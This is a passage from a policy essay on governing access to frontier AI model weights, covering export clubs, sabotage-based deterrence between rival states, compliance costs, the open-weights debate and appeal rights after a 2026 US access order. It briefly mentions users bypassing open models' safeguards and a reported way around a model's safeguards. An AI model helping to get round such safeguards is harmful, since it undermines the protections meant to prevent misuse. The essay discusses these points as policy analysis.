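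The United States and its allies could form a group like CoCom to control access to weights. They could agree on minimum security standards, so that thieves could not target the ally with the weakest rules, and forbid their labs to send dangerous weights abroad. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the group could not stop Chinese developers from publishing them. China would have to be a member, as the Soviet Union was of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Chinese government might accept limits on models that could help terrorists make a pathogen, because such models would threaten China too. It would have much less reason to join a group that protected an American commercial lead.

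### Threats between rivals

A rival state that wants the weights for itself won't join a club to withhold them, but it might fear retaliation. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others, the others sabotage its project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. Each state would know this and hold back.

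The proposal is mainly about stopping a state from building an overwhelming system, and sabotage is poorly suited to punishing the theft of an existing one. A saboteur can damage a large data center but can't find and destroy every disk that holds a copy of the weights. The threat of sabotage would matter more if the thief needed that data center to make the stolen model stronger.

Critics doubt that it would work even for its main purpose. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in 2025 that states can't see each other's progress well enough, haven't agreed on what would justify an attack and can't be sure that sabotage would succeed. Analysts at RAND also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to strike back after an attack, whereas under this plan a state would strike first, based on what its spies report.

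Poor visibility is dangerous because it can lead a state to attack harmless projects. Suppose a state assesses its rival's projects 1,000 times, and the rival is making a dangerous bid in 20 of those cases. The state's spies recognize 90 percent of the dangerous bids but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the harmless cases. They would give 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. If the state attacked after every warning, almost three-quarters of its attacks would hit harmless projects. The numbers are invented, but false alarms will outnumber correct warnings whenever dangerous bids are rare enough.

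Rivals could instead agree not to steal or publish certain weights. They would have trouble checking compliance, since a state can hide a few disks much more easily than a missile base. The most realistic agreement may be for each state to secure its own labs against terrorists and criminals, because each would gain something even if the other cheated.

### Who pays

Strict rules take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. Suppose that adequate security costs $500 million a year. A lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 1 percent of it, while a newcomer with $1 billion would spend half. If the law also required the newcomer to have this security before training a powerful model, it might never compete with the established labs.

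Those labs are also helping to write the rules. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted a bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release posing an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, welcomes a test that courts can enforce but warns that companies tend to propose standards they can meet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had published its own blueprint in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it would turn several state laws into federal law and then override the states. Legislators should involve the labs, which know things about their models that legislators don't, but should not let them choose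 which companies have to obey the rules.

Formal backing could also give a few officials great power over which companies succeed. Judge Rita Lin had already found that the government punished Anthropic for criticizing it. A government that could decide who may hold the strongest models might use that power to punish other critics or reward its friends.

The rules would also slow the labs' own work. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. An export rule that covered every foreign employee, as the June order did, could lock many of a lab's engineers out of the model they had built. The highest levels of security, with closed networks and constant escorts, would slow work further. This may be worth accepting for a few models that could do enormous damage, but it would not be worth it for every model a lab trains.

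Outside researchers could lose access too. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that export rules meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk. Rules on weights could backfire similarly if they kept a foreign expert from testing a model for dangerous knowledge.

### The case for publishing weights

Poorer countries would lose most from a general ban on publishing weights. As Just Security points out, most governments, universities and startups will never have the money to build frontier models from scratch. With published weights, they can adapt a model to a local language or legal system and avoid sending private records to an American company. Even richer countries build on published weights. Singapore's national model is based on Alibaba's Qwen, as is K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates.

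Publishing weights also lets independent researchers examine a model in ways that a hosted service does not allow, and it limits what the leading labs can charge. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organized an open letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Masnick (2026). All of these companies have a commercial interest in whether weights are published, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic has never published a model's weights.

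Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has argued that open-weight models discourage investment in better ones. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* disagrees and favors a mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive tools can spread widely. In an earlier paper, Ball judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks in 2025, but said this could change.

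The reply is strongest for a small number of models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that open weights help research and widen access, but stresses that nobody can recall them and that users can bypass their safeguards. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, its benefits to a university would not outweigh the danger of releasing its weights to everyone. The university could instead use a slightly weaker open model, or a hosted version of the dangerous one with its worst abilities blocked.

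Governments could hold back such a model without a general ban. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open models should face the same duty to reduce risks as closed ones. Just Security has recommended a model-by-model approach, because broad export controls would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. Governments could, for example, require developers to test for a short list of catastrophic abilities before publishing any model, and most models would pass. But a developer in a country without such a rule could publish an equally dangerous model, so the test would protect the public only as long as the other leading countries required one too.

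### Who could join, and who could appeal

For a few days in June 2026, the US government decided which companies could use Anthropic's Mythos model. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported on June 26 that some companies could use it again. Reddie quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex. A company that was not on the list could ask to be added, but it had no published test to meet.

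Rules for admitting new labs are harder to design than rules for new customers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admits members by consensus, and India has been trying to join since 2016 over objections from China and others. If the leading labs had a similar veto, any one of them could keep out a competitor and claim to be acting out of caution. A regulator would be a better judge if it published its security standard in advance and admitted any lab that met it.

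The June order to Anthropic also shows how little an excluded party may be able to do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and open process set out in law. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the order a week later. Such lawsuits are hard to bring because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies.

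The Constitution may offer a better route. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, requiring censors to go to court promptly and prove that a ban was justified. A regulator seeking to stop a lab from publishing weights could have to do the same, with a judge examining any secret evidence in private.

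This would help an American lab much more than a hospital in Nairobi that wanted to use its model, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Unless Congress or an international body gave them some way to appeal, foreign users would be in much the same position as a newcomer the men of Matinicus had voted down.
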